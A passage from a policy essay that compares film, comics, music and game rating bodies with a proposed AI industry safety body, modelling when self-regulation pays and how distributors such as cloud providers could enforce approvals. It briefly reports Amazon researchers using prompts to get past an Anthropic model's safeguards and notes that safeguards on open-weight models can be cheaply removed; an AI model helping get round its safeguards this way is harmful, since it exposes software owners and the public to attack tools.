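| Comics | Senate hearings open, 21 April 1954 | Association announced, 7 September 1954 | Under five months |
| Film | Supreme Court rulings, 22 April 1968 | Ratings begin, 1 November 1968 | Six months |
| Music | Senate hearing, 19 September 1985 | Labelling agreement, 1 November 1985 | Six weeks |
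| Games | Senate hearing, 9 December 1993 | ESRB due to take submissions, 1 September 1994 | Nine months |

All five cases ended with an industry scheme, so they cannot show how often companies face a similar threat and do nothing.

### When a body is worth its cost

An industry gains from founding a rating body when

(p0 − p1) × L > C

Here p0 is the chance of a law if the industry does nothing, and p1 is the chance once the body exists. L is what the law would cost the industry. C is what the body costs, including any sales that members lose by following its rules.

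Suppose a law would cost an industry $1 billion, and a rating body costing $60 million would cut the chance of that law from 30 percent to 10 percent. The industry would spend $60 million to reduce its expected loss by $200 million. If an election or a court ruling cut the chance of the law to 5 percent before anyone founded the body, even removing the remaining risk entirely would save only $50 million, less than the body would cost. With these costs, the incentive disappears once the chance of a law without the body falls below 6 percent.

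C was very high for cigarette advertising, because the tobacco companies would have lost many future smokers under an effective rule. In the 1960s their trade organisation recommended that they avoid sponsoring programmes for young audiences, but Cusumano and colleagues report that the average teenager still saw more than 100 cigarette advertisements a month. The companies offered to stop advertising on television and radio only when regulators were considering a ban. They wanted immunity from antitrust law in return, but Congress banned the advertisements anyway.

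The formula leaves out benefits unrelated to the law. In 1934 the studios also wanted to end the Catholic boycott, which would have given them good reason to regulate themselves even if Roosevelt had taken no interest in films.

### The free-rider problem

The formula treats the industry as a single decision-maker, but each firm chooses for itself. Suppose the industry in the example has ten equal firms. Each would pay $6 million to join, and each one's membership would lower the chance of a law by two percentage points. A firm's share of the law's cost is $100 million, so joining saves it $2 million and saves the other nine $18 million between them. A firm that considers only its own profits will stay out and hope that the others join. If all ten do this, the industry has no rating body, and the chance of a law stays at 30 percent.

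A very large firm may join regardless. A firm with 40 percent of the industry would pay $24 million and lower the chance of a law by eight percentage points. Its share of the law's cost is $400 million, so that reduction is worth $32 million to it. Industries with a few big companies should therefore find it easier to start a rating body.

Comics publishers had already adopted a code in 1948, but only a third of them subscribed to it, according to History Matters' introduction to the later Comics Magazine Association of America code. *History of Comics Censorship, Part 1* (2019), by the Comic Book Legal Defense Fund, blames the code's failure on uneven participation and a lack of standards for reviewing comics. By 1954 the lawyer for the association behind it had more or less admitted to the Senate that the code had failed, as WNYC's *Senate Subcommittee on Juvenile Delinquency* recounts.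 Horror comics were selling well, and a publisher who gave them up would have lost readers to competitors who didn't.

Film studios had the same problem before 1934. Koppes compares them to a cartel whose members are always tempted to cheat, except that studios cheated by releasing racier films instead of cutting prices. Each of these films brought the whole industry closer to censorship, but the studio that made it kept the profits.

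Computer-game publishers were the most successful free riders. Few of them needed the ESRB, because anyone could make a game for a personal computer without the manufacturer's permission, whereas console makers could require a rating from every publisher that wanted to sell games for their machines. Some computer-game publishers used ESRB ratings, some used RSAC labels, and many used no rating. Maher writes that the senators were satisfied with the console ratings and called no more hearings, so the unrated computer games escaped attention for five years.

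### How strict a body has to be

Once an industry has a body, its members still have to decide how much to restrain themselves. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, give an answer using pollution as their example. Firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers see the result and decide whether to organise and lobby for stricter rules, which costs them time and money. If they do, the two sides compete for influence over the law. Consumers stay out of politics when

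U(voluntary controls) ≥ U(law) − k

where U is the benefit they get from each outcome and k is the cost of organising and lobbying.

For instance, if a law would be worth $100 million to consumers and a campaign for it would cost them $30 million, firms have to offer voluntary controls worth at least $70 million to prevent the campaign. If the campaign would cost more than $100 million, the threat isn't credible and firms don't have to offer anything. If it would cost only $2 million, firms would have to offer almost as much as the law would provide, and might prefer to fight. (This example ignores that, in the full model, voluntary controls also change the law that a fight would produce.) Self-regulation therefore appears when organising is neither too hard nor too easy, and it can fall short of the law by as much as the campaign would have cost.

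In a 1998 version of the paper, Maxwell and colleagues test this on seventeen toxic chemicals that the government did not regulate at the time. American releases of these chemicals fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992. Releases were lower in states with more conservation group members per head, even after adjusting for the possibility that pollution itself makes people join such groups. This supports the theory, but the national decline may have another cause. From 1987 the federal government required companies to disclose toxic releases, and the publicity could have embarrassed them even where they expected no new law.

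*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models a self-regulatory organization (SRO) that polices fraud. In the model, as *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation* (Van Koten, 2018) explains it, a customer hires an agent, such as a broker, to make an investment. Only the agent sees the outcome, so the agent can report a bad result and keep the difference. The customer can discourage this by paying a bonus for good results, having someone investigate bad ones, or both. More frequent investigations mean smaller bonuses. The SRO exists to benefit the agents, who prefer large bonuses, so on its own it investigates very rarely.

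The SRO chooses differently when the government can also investigate. Suppose the government wants someone to check 30 percent of bad reports. If the SRO checks 10 percent, the government will check another 20 percent. Government investigations are more expensive, and agents bear part of the extra cost, so the SRO prefers to check the full 30 percent itself, but no more. DeMarzo and colleagues conclude that an SRO under threat enforces "just enough to pre-empt any government enforcement".

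In the model, how much the SRO does depends on what the government would do in its place, and the government will do less if its own checks are expensive or its staff lack expertise. Weak tests could therefore be enough for a private AI tester if the public tester is also weak.

The result also depends on the government being able to see how strict the SRO is before deciding what to do. Van Koten changes that assumption and lets an SRO announce stricter checks than it carries out. His model then predicts that the SRO will do no investigating and leave everything to the government, and his laboratory experiments with human players supported this prediction. He proposes a fairly light remedy, in which a public supervisor verifies that the SRO does what it has announced and punishes it if it doesn't.

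Film and game ratings are relatively easy to check, because anyone can watch the film or play the game after release and compare it with the rating. An outsider would find it much harder to tell whether an AI body had tested a model thoroughly or had only run a few easy tests. The AI body would therefore need more supervision than the ESRB did.

### What happened when the threat to games receded

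In 2005, California banned the sale or rental of violent video games to anyone under eighteen, with fines of up to $1,000. The Supreme Court struck down the law 7–2 in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). The Court held that games have the same free-speech protection as books and films, and it refused to create a new exception for violent material sold to children. Two of the seven justices who voted against the law objected only to its vague wording and left room for a more precise one. Lower courts had been blocking similar laws for a decade, so the chance that one would survive had fallen gradually, and after the ruling it was very small.

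The ESRB carried on, and a decade later Cusumano and colleagues wrote that almost all video games sold in the United States and Canada had its ratings. This suggests that the threat of law was not the only thing sustaining the ESRB, since publishers would otherwise probably have started asking whether it was still worth the money.

One reason is that the ESRB had helped the industry win. The Court cited the rating system, and government surveys of how well shops followed it, as evidence that a law would add little. If the publishers had closed the ESRB after the ruling, the next state to pass a law could have argued that parents now had no other help. The low legal risk after 2011 is therefore p1, the risk with a body in place, and nobody knows what p0, the risk without one, would have been.

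Ratings can also help sales. Nintendo had removed the blood from the first *Mortal Kombat* on its console. In September 1994, just before the new ratings started, it left all the gore in the sequel and added a makeshift warning for under-seventeens. A publisher can defend a violent game more easily if the box warned parents about it. Shops and console makers had also built the ratings into their own policies by then, and keeping an established board cost little compared with the value of the games it rated.

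The Comics Code survived even longer after Congress lost interest. Marvel used it until 2001, and DC and Archie until 2011. The threat of law seems to explain the founding of these bodies much better than their survival.

### Whether AI companies face a comparable threat

The abandoned White House order was the closest American equivalent to Lieberman's bill. Without it, the legal pressure on AI developers comes mainly from three states and the European Union.

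California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, describes a law that relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public officials check their claims, and that has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and gives them 72 hours to report an incident (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028.

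A private body cannot prevent laws that already exist, though it might persuade legislators not to pass stricter ones. The penalties in those existing laws are also small. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company the law covers. A developer that expected to earn $500 million a month from a new model would lose $1.5 billion by holding it back for three months. It might accept that loss to avoid a disaster or a much harsher law, but not to avoid New York's fine.

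The state laws may still have influenced what SAFA's planners chose to offer. They want the body to write rules for incident reports and certify auditors, and the states have begun to require incident reports and audits. None of the three states has created an office that must approve models before release, and SAFA's published plan doesn't include approval either. Likewise, the film industry chose age ratings in 1968, when it feared laws setting age limits. An industry body designed to head off reporting rules is unlikely to volunteer to stop releases, which would be much more expensive.

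The EU has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, 2026). A company with a turnover of $100 billion could be fined up to $3 billion, which is enough to affect a decision about a release. But an American body would reduce this risk only if the Commission accepted its tests as good evidence. The Commission also has to be willing to use its powers and able to test models well. Under DeMarzo and colleagues' model, a private body would match the enforcement it expected from the Commission, however severe the written law was.

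Federal pressure has been strong at times but inconsistent. President Trump signed an order in December 2025 that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Six months later his administration used export controls against Anthropic's models, and in September 2026 he told AI companies to police themselves. The game companies had a much clearer choice in 1994 because they knew which bill they were trying to stop, what its sponsor wanted and when their ratings had to be ready. An AI company can't be sure that joining a standards body will reduce its risk from the next executive decision.

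Some AI companies also want legislation. Dario Amodei has asked for a federal agency that could block Anthropic's own releases, and a national law could be cheaper for a developer than different rules in every state. For these companies, L may be small or even negative, so under the formula they have little reason to found a body as a substitute for law. They might still want one as a first step toward legislation, or because they think the risks are serious.

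Free riding is a further weakness. SAFA's planners did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models at the start. If one of these companies caused a serious accident, Congress would probably pass a law that applied to SAFA's members as well. The members would then have paid for the body without avoiding the law. The small number of frontier developers should make cooperation easier, but this only helps if most of them join.

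The current threat of law looks strong enough to lead the AI industry to set up a body that sets standards and certifies auditors, but it is probably too weak and changeable to make companies hold back a profitable model for long.

### Who bears the harm

Parents who worry about films and games usually pay for them too. They can refuse to buy a game, complain to a shop or stop going to the cinema, as Catholics did in 1934. They also vote, so a company that ignores them risks both lost sales and a new law. A rating body that reassures parents can therefore earn back some of its costs.

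AI customers have this kind of influence over some problems. A hospital can refuse to buy a model that invents medical facts. Catastrophic harm is different because most victims of an engineered disease or an attack on a power grid would never have bought anything from the developer, so they have no purchases to withhold. Customers might even prefer a model with fewer safeguards, since safeguards sometimes block legitimate work. Safety against these harms therefore brings in little extra revenue.

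For the same reason, the most optimistic result in Maxwell and colleagues' paper does not apply here. They find that, under certain conditions, firms and consumers both do better when voluntary controls prevent a political fight. But in their model, the people who buy the product also suffer the pollution and judge whether the firms have offered enough. If AI companies satisfied their customers and a few legislators, everyone else could still be in danger without having agreed to the companies' controls. The general public is also very expensive to organise, and in the model, high organising costs let firms offer little or nothing.

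Nuclear power is a more encouraging precedent, because a nuclear accident also harms people who aren't the company's customers. American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, and Cusumano and colleagues write that observers credit it with making plants safer. Chemical companies began a similar programme, Responsible Care, after the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India, but studies found that it mostly failed to bring substantial environmental improvements. Nuclear operators were fewer and more alike than chemical companies, and they had reason to fear that one company's accident would turn the public against all of them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could also punish any operator that ignored the institute. Frontier AI developers are few, and they too could all suffer from one company's disaster, but the United States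 has no equivalent regulator to punish a developer that ignores SAFA.

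## How theatres, shops and platforms make a voluntary rating binding

Most entertainment rating bodies had no regulator to enforce their ratings either. They relied on the theatres, shops and platforms that carried the work. A film producer who skipped the Production Code Administration's review could lose more in theatre revenue than making the cuts it wanted would have cost.

The rating body doesn't have to punish anyone, because distributors check for its decision or seal when they choose what to carry. Distributors can stop checking, as theatres and comics sellers eventually did, but console makers have kept checking for more than thirty years.

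### The studios' theatres

In the PCA's early years, five companies made films, distributed them and owned theatres: Paramount, Warner Bros., Twentieth Century-Fox, RKO and Loew's, which owned MGM. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *United States v. Paramount Pictures* (1948), in 1945 the five had an interest in 3,137 of the country's 18,076 theatres, or about 17 percent, but those theatres paid 45 percent of the American rental income of the eight film companies in the case.

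The studios' theatres brought in so much because they included most of the first-run theatres in the big cities, where new films opened at the highest prices. A film that opened well there was also easier to sell to smaller theatres later. By agreeing to show only approved films, five companies could ruin the launch of almost any unapproved film, even though they had a stake in fewer than one-fifth of theatres.

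The prospect of losing the theatres was probably a stronger deterrent than the association's $25,000 fine (roughly $600,000 in today's money), because a hit film could earn far more than that.

The Court found that the companies had broken antitrust law in how they priced and booked films, and sent the question of theatre ownership back to a lower court. Over the next decade all five companies separated from their theatres. Independent theatre chains had less reason to protect the studios' Code than the studios did. They badly needed films that people would pay to see, because television was taking their audience and Hollywood was making fewer films.

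The director Otto Preminger tested the new situation with *The Moon Is Blue*, a comedy whose characters talk lightly about seduction and virginity. The PCA refused it a seal, and the association's board rejected Preminger's appeal. United Artists, a distributor that owned no theatres, released the film anyway in 1953. Some of the circuits that had recently belonged to studios booked it, and it earned about $3.5 million in rentals, making it one of the year's more successful films. Two years later United Artists left the association and released Preminger's *The Man with the Golden Arm*, about a heroin addict, again without a seal. The Code still banned films about drug addiction, but the association dropped the ban in 1956.

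The PCA's decline had other causes besides the loss of the theatres. Howard Hughes had already made a lot of money in 1946 with *The Outlaw*, which stayed in theatres after the association withdrew its seal over the advertising. In 1952 the Court gave films free-speech protection, which made local censorship less of a threat and gave studios less reason to fear a controversial release. The decline was gradual, and most Hollywood producers kept submitting their films until 1968. By then, though, even the biggest companies were finding ways to avoid the seal. In 1966 MGM released *Blow-Up* without one through a subsidiary that did not belong to the association.

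### Wholesalers, Dell and the comic shops

Comics reached readers through hundreds of regional wholesalers, who delivered bundles of magazines to newsstands and drugstores. A wholesaler earned little from any one comic but could lose a shop's valuable business if angry parents complained there. The Comics Code seal let wholesalers avoid these complaints without reading the comics. Wholesalers lost little income by refusing unsealed comics, and some returned bundles from the horror publisher EC unopened.

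Wholesalers made an exception for Dell, the largest comics publisher of the time. Dell refused to join the association in 1954 because it thought membership would lend its good name to publishers of crime and horror. (Its absence makes the association's claim to represent 90 percent of the industry's output hard to believe.) Dell published Disney and Warner Bros. cartoon characters and printed its own pledge to parents. Wholesalers kept carrying its comics because parents already trusted them and they sold very well, so the Code was binding mainly on publishers that wholesalers could do without.

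Marvel found in 1971 that it could also do without the seal, at least for a while. The federal health department had asked Marvel's editor, Stan Lee, for a story warning readers about drugs. Lee wrote one for *The Amazing Spider-Man*, but the Comics Code Authority would not approve it because it showed drug use. Marvel published the story in three issues without the seal, distributors carried them, and they sold well. The publishers changed the Code the same year to permit stories that condemned drugs. Wholesalers had little reason to refuse a famous superhero in a story the government had requested, but the episode still showed other publishers that an unsealed comic could reach the newsstands.

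Specialist comic shops did more lasting damage to the Code. From the early 1970s, publishers began selling to these shops through separate distributors. The shops got a larger discount but could not return unsold copies. Their customers were mostly older fans, so owners didn't need a seal to reassure parents. In 1981 Marvel released the first issue of *Dazzler* only through comic shops and sold more than 400,000 copies. DC dropped the seal from *Swamp Thing* in 1984 and kept publishing the series.

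As newsstand sales shrank, publishers depended less on wholesalers who cared about the Code. Marvel replaced the seal with its own ratings when it left the Code, and DC and Archie lost no important outlet when they gave up the seal ten years later.

### Console makers and game shops

Console makers have more control over distribution than the studios ever had. A theatre owner could always book an unapproved film, but a publisher needs a licence from Nintendo to sell a game for a Nintendo machine.

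The console makers planned from the start to use their licences to enforce ratings. According to *The Ratings Game, Part 3*, they knew they could make ratings universal by keeping unrated games off their machines. Computer games made up at most 15 percent of the market, and consoles covered nearly all the rest. Checking for a rating also added little work, because the manufacturers already had to approve each game.

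Johnny Wilson, who edited the magazine *Computer Gaming World*, worried more about the shops. He predicted in 1994 that retailers who thought of themselves as family stores would refuse games rated unsuitable for children. That happened with the harshest rating, Adults Only. Walmart and other large American chains would not stock such games, and Nintendo, Sony and Microsoft would not allow them on their consoles. (How carefully shops check the age of people buying M-rated games is a separate matter.)

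In 2007 the ESRB gave *Manhunt 2*, a game in which the player murders people in gruesome ways, an Adults Only rating. Sony and Nintendo, whose consoles were the only ones the game was made for, said they would not allow Adults Only games on them. The publisher, Take-Two, postponed the game, toned down the violence and released it a few months later with an M rating. The console makers' policies left Take-Two no practical way to sell the original version, even though the ESRB never ordered any changes.

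Publishers of computer games can sell them without an ESRB rating on Steam, the largest online shop for such games. In 2015 Steam sold *Hatred*, a game about a mass killer, even though the ESRB had rated it Adults Only. But Steam, like most online shops, depends on payment companies. In July 2025, after campaigners appealed to those companies, Valve, which runs Steam, removed a number of sexual games and told publishers that they had to follow the rules of its payment processors and card networks.

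### What an NC-17 costs

In 1990, the film board replaced its X rating with NC-17. The studios' association hoped the new name would free serious films for adults from the X's link with pornography. But many theatres, including the large Cinemark chain, refused films with the new rating too. Some newspapers and television stations would not advertise them, and Blockbuster, then the largest video rental chain, would not stock them. Studio contracts commonly require directors to deliver a film that can get an R or milder rating, so most directors cut the film long before a theatre has to decide whether to show it.

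The studio MGM gave the NC-17 rating its biggest commercial test in 1995 with *Showgirls*. The film cost about $45 million, opened in nearly 1,400 theatres and took about $20 million in the United States. Critics hated it, so the rating doesn't explain all of its losses, but no other NC-17 film earned more there for decades.

Film companies found it easier to avoid the rating in the home video market. In the 2000s they sold discs with extra scenes as "unrated" editions, which were stocked by many shops that would not carry NC-17 films. Because the longer versions had no rating, selling them didn't break the shops' policies. Streaming services don't need theatres. Netflix released *Blonde*, a drama about Marilyn Monroe, with an NC-17 in 2022, and subscribers could watch it at home after a short run in a few theatres.

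Theatres have also become less strict. In October 2024 the horror film *Terrifier 3* opened unrated in about 2,500 American theatres and earned more than $50 million. The chains still had policies on NC-17 films, but they were willing to book a gory unrated film when they expected it to sell.

### When distributors have leverage

A maker who thinks only about money will accept a rating body's demands when

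s × (1 − d) × R > c

R is the revenue the maker expects, and s is the share of it that comes through distributors who refuse unapproved work. The fraction of those distributors' customers who will find the product elsewhere is d, and the cost of complying, including changes and delay, is c.

Suppose a producer in the 1940s expected a film to earn $2 million, 45 percent of it from theatres that refused unapproved films. If a fifth of those theatres' customers would have gone to another theatre to see it, releasing it without a seal of approval would cost the producer $720,000. The producer would therefore accept cuts to the film that reduced its earnings by $500,000. If the refusing theatres supplied only 10 percent of revenue, the loss would be $160,000, and the producer would release the film uncut.

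A voluntary rating is easiest to make binding where there are few distributors, because a handful of decisions then cover most of the market. Five studios or three console makers can agree on a policy much more easily than thousands of shops can.

The distributors also need a shared interest in the rule, since each can profit by breaking it. If every other theatre in town refuses a scandalous film, the one that shows it will sell a lot of tickets. The studios' theatres refused such films because their owners wanted the Code to survive, and began showing them once the theatres had different owners. Console makers have less to gain from breaking the rule. When Sony refuses a game, no competitor can sell it to PlayStation owners, so Sony loses one game's fees but few customers.

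Finally, makers must have no good alternative to the distributors that require a rating. Comic shops gave publishers somewhere else to sell, without persuading any wholesaler to change his mind. A new outlet may make little difference while it is small, so the rating body can look secure until a few large makers discover that they no longer need the old distributors.

### Who could refuse an AI model

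Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the three largest American cloud services, so there are few distributors to organise. Each company could stop selling its customers access to an unapproved model, or refuse to let the developer run the model on the company's computers at all.

If cloud companies refused to resell an unapproved model, they would hurt its developer less than losing the first-run theatres hurt a film producer, because the large developers also sell directly to the public. Suppose a developer expects a new model to earn $6 billion in a year, with 40 percent of that coming through cloud companies. If half of those customers switched to buying directly, the refusal would cost the developer $1.2 billion. If getting approval meant a three-month delay that cost $1.5 billion, the developer would release the model without it. A refusal to run the model would be far more serious, because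 Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing power and would have little to sell without it.

Cloud companies could do much of this with existing technology. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI models while people are using them, and finds that fifteen rely on technology major providers already use commercially. The paper draws on a proposal by Lennart Heim and colleagues that cloud companies keep records, verify what customers do and enforce rules. But Ansari assumes that whoever runs the model cooperates and that the user has limited or moderate skill. The first assumption fails if, for example, a customer lies about which model it is running. Ansari finds none of the twenty methods adequate against a government with advanced capabilities that runs its own models.

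No large cloud company appears to have refused a frontier model because it lacked a safety approval. The closest case is Amazon's part in the government's action against Anthropic in June 2026. 李 reports in *Anthropic全球下架Mythos和Fable模型的“幕后推手”*, drawing on the *Wall Street Journal* and Axios, that Amazon's researchers used particular prompts to get past the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5, which then found security flaws in at least four programs. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called senior officials, including the Treasury secretary. The government tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw its newest models and imposed the export controls when that failed.

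The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026) reports that the controls applied only to foreign nationals, including those inside the United States, but Anthropic turned the models off for everyone. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June.

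Amazon sells Anthropic's models through its cloud, so it could have acted on its findings itself. It called the government instead, although some people familiar with the call told the *Journal* that Jassy had only meant to give a general warning. Andrew Morris, who founded the security company GreyNoise, thought the findings fell well short of truly dangerous information, and nobody showed that Amazon had got past the further safeguards against writing working attacks. A cloud company that refused models on its own judgement would have to settle such disputes itself, which is one reason it might prefer to rely on an outside body's approval.

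### Developers that own the clouds

Google, one of SAFA's planners, develops frontier models and runs one of the three clouds, which makes it the closest equivalent to a studio with its own theatres. Amazon and Microsoft are not among SAFA's planners, but both belong to the Frontier Model Forum and have invested heavily in frontier developers, Amazon in Anthropic and Microsoft in OpenAI. If all three clouds backed SAFA, it would have power over distribution much like the PCA's.

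It is less clear whether the cloud companies would share an interest in refusing models. Amazon invests in Anthropic, supplies it with chips and uses its best models to look for flaws in Amazon's own software, so blocking an Anthropic model would hurt Amazon. Google has also invested in Anthropic and rents it computing power. The studios did business with one another too, but the PCA rarely made them do more than trim a film or drop a few scenes. A cloud company that turned away a leading model for months could lose large customers to a competitor that kept it.

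A cloud owner might be more eager to refuse a rival's model. Google, for example, could use an approval rule to keep a competitor off its cloud while easily approving its own models. The antitrust case against the studios ended with the five companies giving up their theatres, and an agreement among cloud companies to refuse certain models would also raise antitrust questions.

### App stores, government buyers and insurers

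Apple and Google run the main app stores for most phones outside China, and both have removed AI apps in particular countries. In February 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea after the country's privacy regulator objected to how it handled personal data. The objection was not based on any test of whether the model was dangerous. People could still use DeepSeek in a browser or download the model's weights, so an app store's refusal to carry an app makes the model less convenient to use but doesn't keep it off the market.

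Governments buy enough to influence developers, and the Pentagon has already turned away one frontier developer, Anthropic, which it flagged as a supply-chain risk (Zafar, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*). But that dispute was about limits Anthropic wanted to put on military use of its models. Punishing a developer for its restrictions weakens a safety body, which a government could instead strengthen by buying only approved models. To get the government's help, SAFA would need a lasting purchasing rule that made its approval a condition.

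An insurer could refuse to cover a developer that releases unapproved models, or charge it more. Insurance can also make a company more careless, because someone else pays for its accidents. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's inspections, conditions and prices more than make up for this carelessness. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks insurance has the most potential for catastrophes that harm people other than customers, where ordinary market pressure is weakest.

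Trout also thinks insurers alone are unlikely to achieve much with frontier AI. A catastrophe could cost far more than a developer owns. Since the developer could not pay the full damages, it has less reason to buy full cover, and an insurer has little influence over a company that can do without insurance. He proposes a law requiring the major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single specialised insurer that they own jointly. The law would forbid a developer from meeting the requirement with an insurer that it owned alone.

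Such an insurer would meet the conditions for leverage well because a developer could not legally go elsewhere, but its power would come from the law. In late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from ordinary business policies. That kind of exclusion treats tested and untested models alike, so it gives a developer no reason to seek approval.

### Open-weight and foreign models

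A developer that publishes its model's weights doesn't need permission from any of these distributors. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation into how American companies use Chinese open-weight models.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and one summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, each costing at least $5,000 for computing and operations. It estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take six months.

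Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one. The use of such models is therefore hard to measure from sales figures, and the usual points of control are missing. SAFA could not ask a distributor to stop a sale because there was no sale. The investigators concentrated on three companies, the third being the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Their findings show that large American companies trust these models with everyday work, but not how common the practice is.

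The best open-weight models have also become dangerous enough for release gatekeeping to matter. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools without human help, at about the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer competes with Zhipu, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology also called the Zhipu model the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber work. The House Homeland Security Committee says someone could remove the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

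Zhipu was already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to it, but the listing did not stop Americans from downloading the model. Attackers have also used Chinese open-weight models. Several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions suffered break-ins in late September and early October, and the chairmen cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

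A rule of refusing products without a seal works better when nearly every respectable maker has one. The publisher Dell stayed outside the Comics Code, but parents already trusted its comics, and wholesalers could have dropped them if parents had lost that trust. SAFA's planners expect it to leave out many open-model developers at first. If it does, many ordinary models will lack its approval, and a cloud company or buyer could learn little from the fact that a model isn't approved.

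Very large open-weight models are a partial exception, because few companies can run them without help. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Analysts quoted in China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026) expected most companies to struggle to deploy it themselves. A cloud company that refused to host it could therefore keep many ordinary business customers from using it.

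Microsoft, Google and Amazon were in early talks in August to host Moonshot's K3, with Moonshot asking for up to 30 percent of the revenue from it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon*. A month earlier, a senior White House official had accused Moonshot of secretly training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, which Moonshot denied, and the Treasury secretary had raised the possibility of sanctions. If cloud companies will negotiate with a developer under that much official suspicion, they are unlikely to turn away a popular model because a private body hasn't approved it.

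The House chairmen want the government to create more leverage. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. A buyer needs something like this before it can refuse a model, because a company can download one, adapt it and sell it under a new name. A ban based on nationality would still not cover American open-weight models, so it would admit an untested American model while excluding a carefully tested Chinese one.

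China may close part of this route. According to the chairmen, some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Neither step would take back the weights people have already downloaded.

The quality of these models limits how long a SAFA refusal would be useful. If the September comparison is right, Zhipu took about five months to match Mythos Preview's hacking ability. A 30-day review of a model with a similar lead could give software companies time to fix flaws before attackers had the same tools. Six months into a refusal, the developer would still be losing sales, but attackers could already download something comparable.

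## How a work is examined, and what happens when the rating proves wrong

Shops that enforce a rating rely on the rating body to have examined the work properly. CARA's raters watch every film in full. The ESRB's raters judge a game from a questionnaire and a video that the publisher supplies, without playing it. As a result, one of the most popular games in the United States went on sale in 2004 with sexual scenes on the disc that the ESRB did not know about. AI reviewers face a harder version of this problem, because even a model's developer does not know everything the model can do.

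### How CARA rates a film

A producer or distributor submits the film with a fee based on the film's cost and the company's yearly income from distribution. Under the Motion Picture Association's rules, the board must view the completed film before issuing a rating. A filmmaker can ask earlier for advice on a script or a few scenes, but the advice does not bind the raters. Because of computer-generated effects, the board sometimes gives a preliminary rating before the most elaborate effects scenes are finished, according to the association's *G is for Golden* (2018).

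Raters must have a child between five and fifteen when they join, and they serve for up to seven years. CARA keeps most of their names secret so that studios and campaigners cannot pressure them. After the screening, each rater fills in a preliminary ballot before hearing the others' views. They then discuss the film, agree on a rating and fill in a final ballot listing the content that required it. The chairperson or a senior rater uses these ballots to write the descriptor, a short phrase such as "sexual content" that appears beside the rating.

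A few of the criteria are almost mechanical. A film that uses one of the harsher sexual swearwords once, as an expletive, gets at least a PG-13. A second use brings an R, unless two-thirds of the raters vote that most parents would accept a PG-13 in that context. Most criteria need more judgement. For example, violence in a PG-13 film can be realistic, or it can be extreme or persistent, but generally not both.

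The company can accept the rating, cut the film and resubmit it, or appeal. The board may watch several versions of one film, and the chairperson can space out the screenings because raters who keep seeing the same material may become less sensitive to it.

On appeal, a separate board, made up mostly of people from film companies and theatre chains, watches the film. The company appealing the rating and CARA each get fifteen minutes to argue and ten to reply. They may not mention how the rating would affect ticket sales. The board then votes by secret ballot, and it can overturn the rating only if two-thirds of those voting find it "clearly erroneous". A successful appeal moves the film only to the next milder rating.

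Appeals are rare. CARA (2024) says it rates about 500 to 600 films a year and usually receives fewer than five appeals. Studios may think most ratings are fair, but they may also find it easier to cut a few seconds from a film than to persuade two-thirds of the appeals board.

Once CARA certifies a rating, every copy shown or sold under it must be identical to the copy the raters saw. CARA may keep a copy for comparison. A company that breaks the rules can lose the rating and must then withdraw all rated copies from theatres and ask home-video distributors to return theirs.

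CARA can work this way because a film lasts about two hours and is the same at every showing. People may disagree with the raters' judgement, but the raters have seen everything the audience will see.

### How the ESRB rates a game

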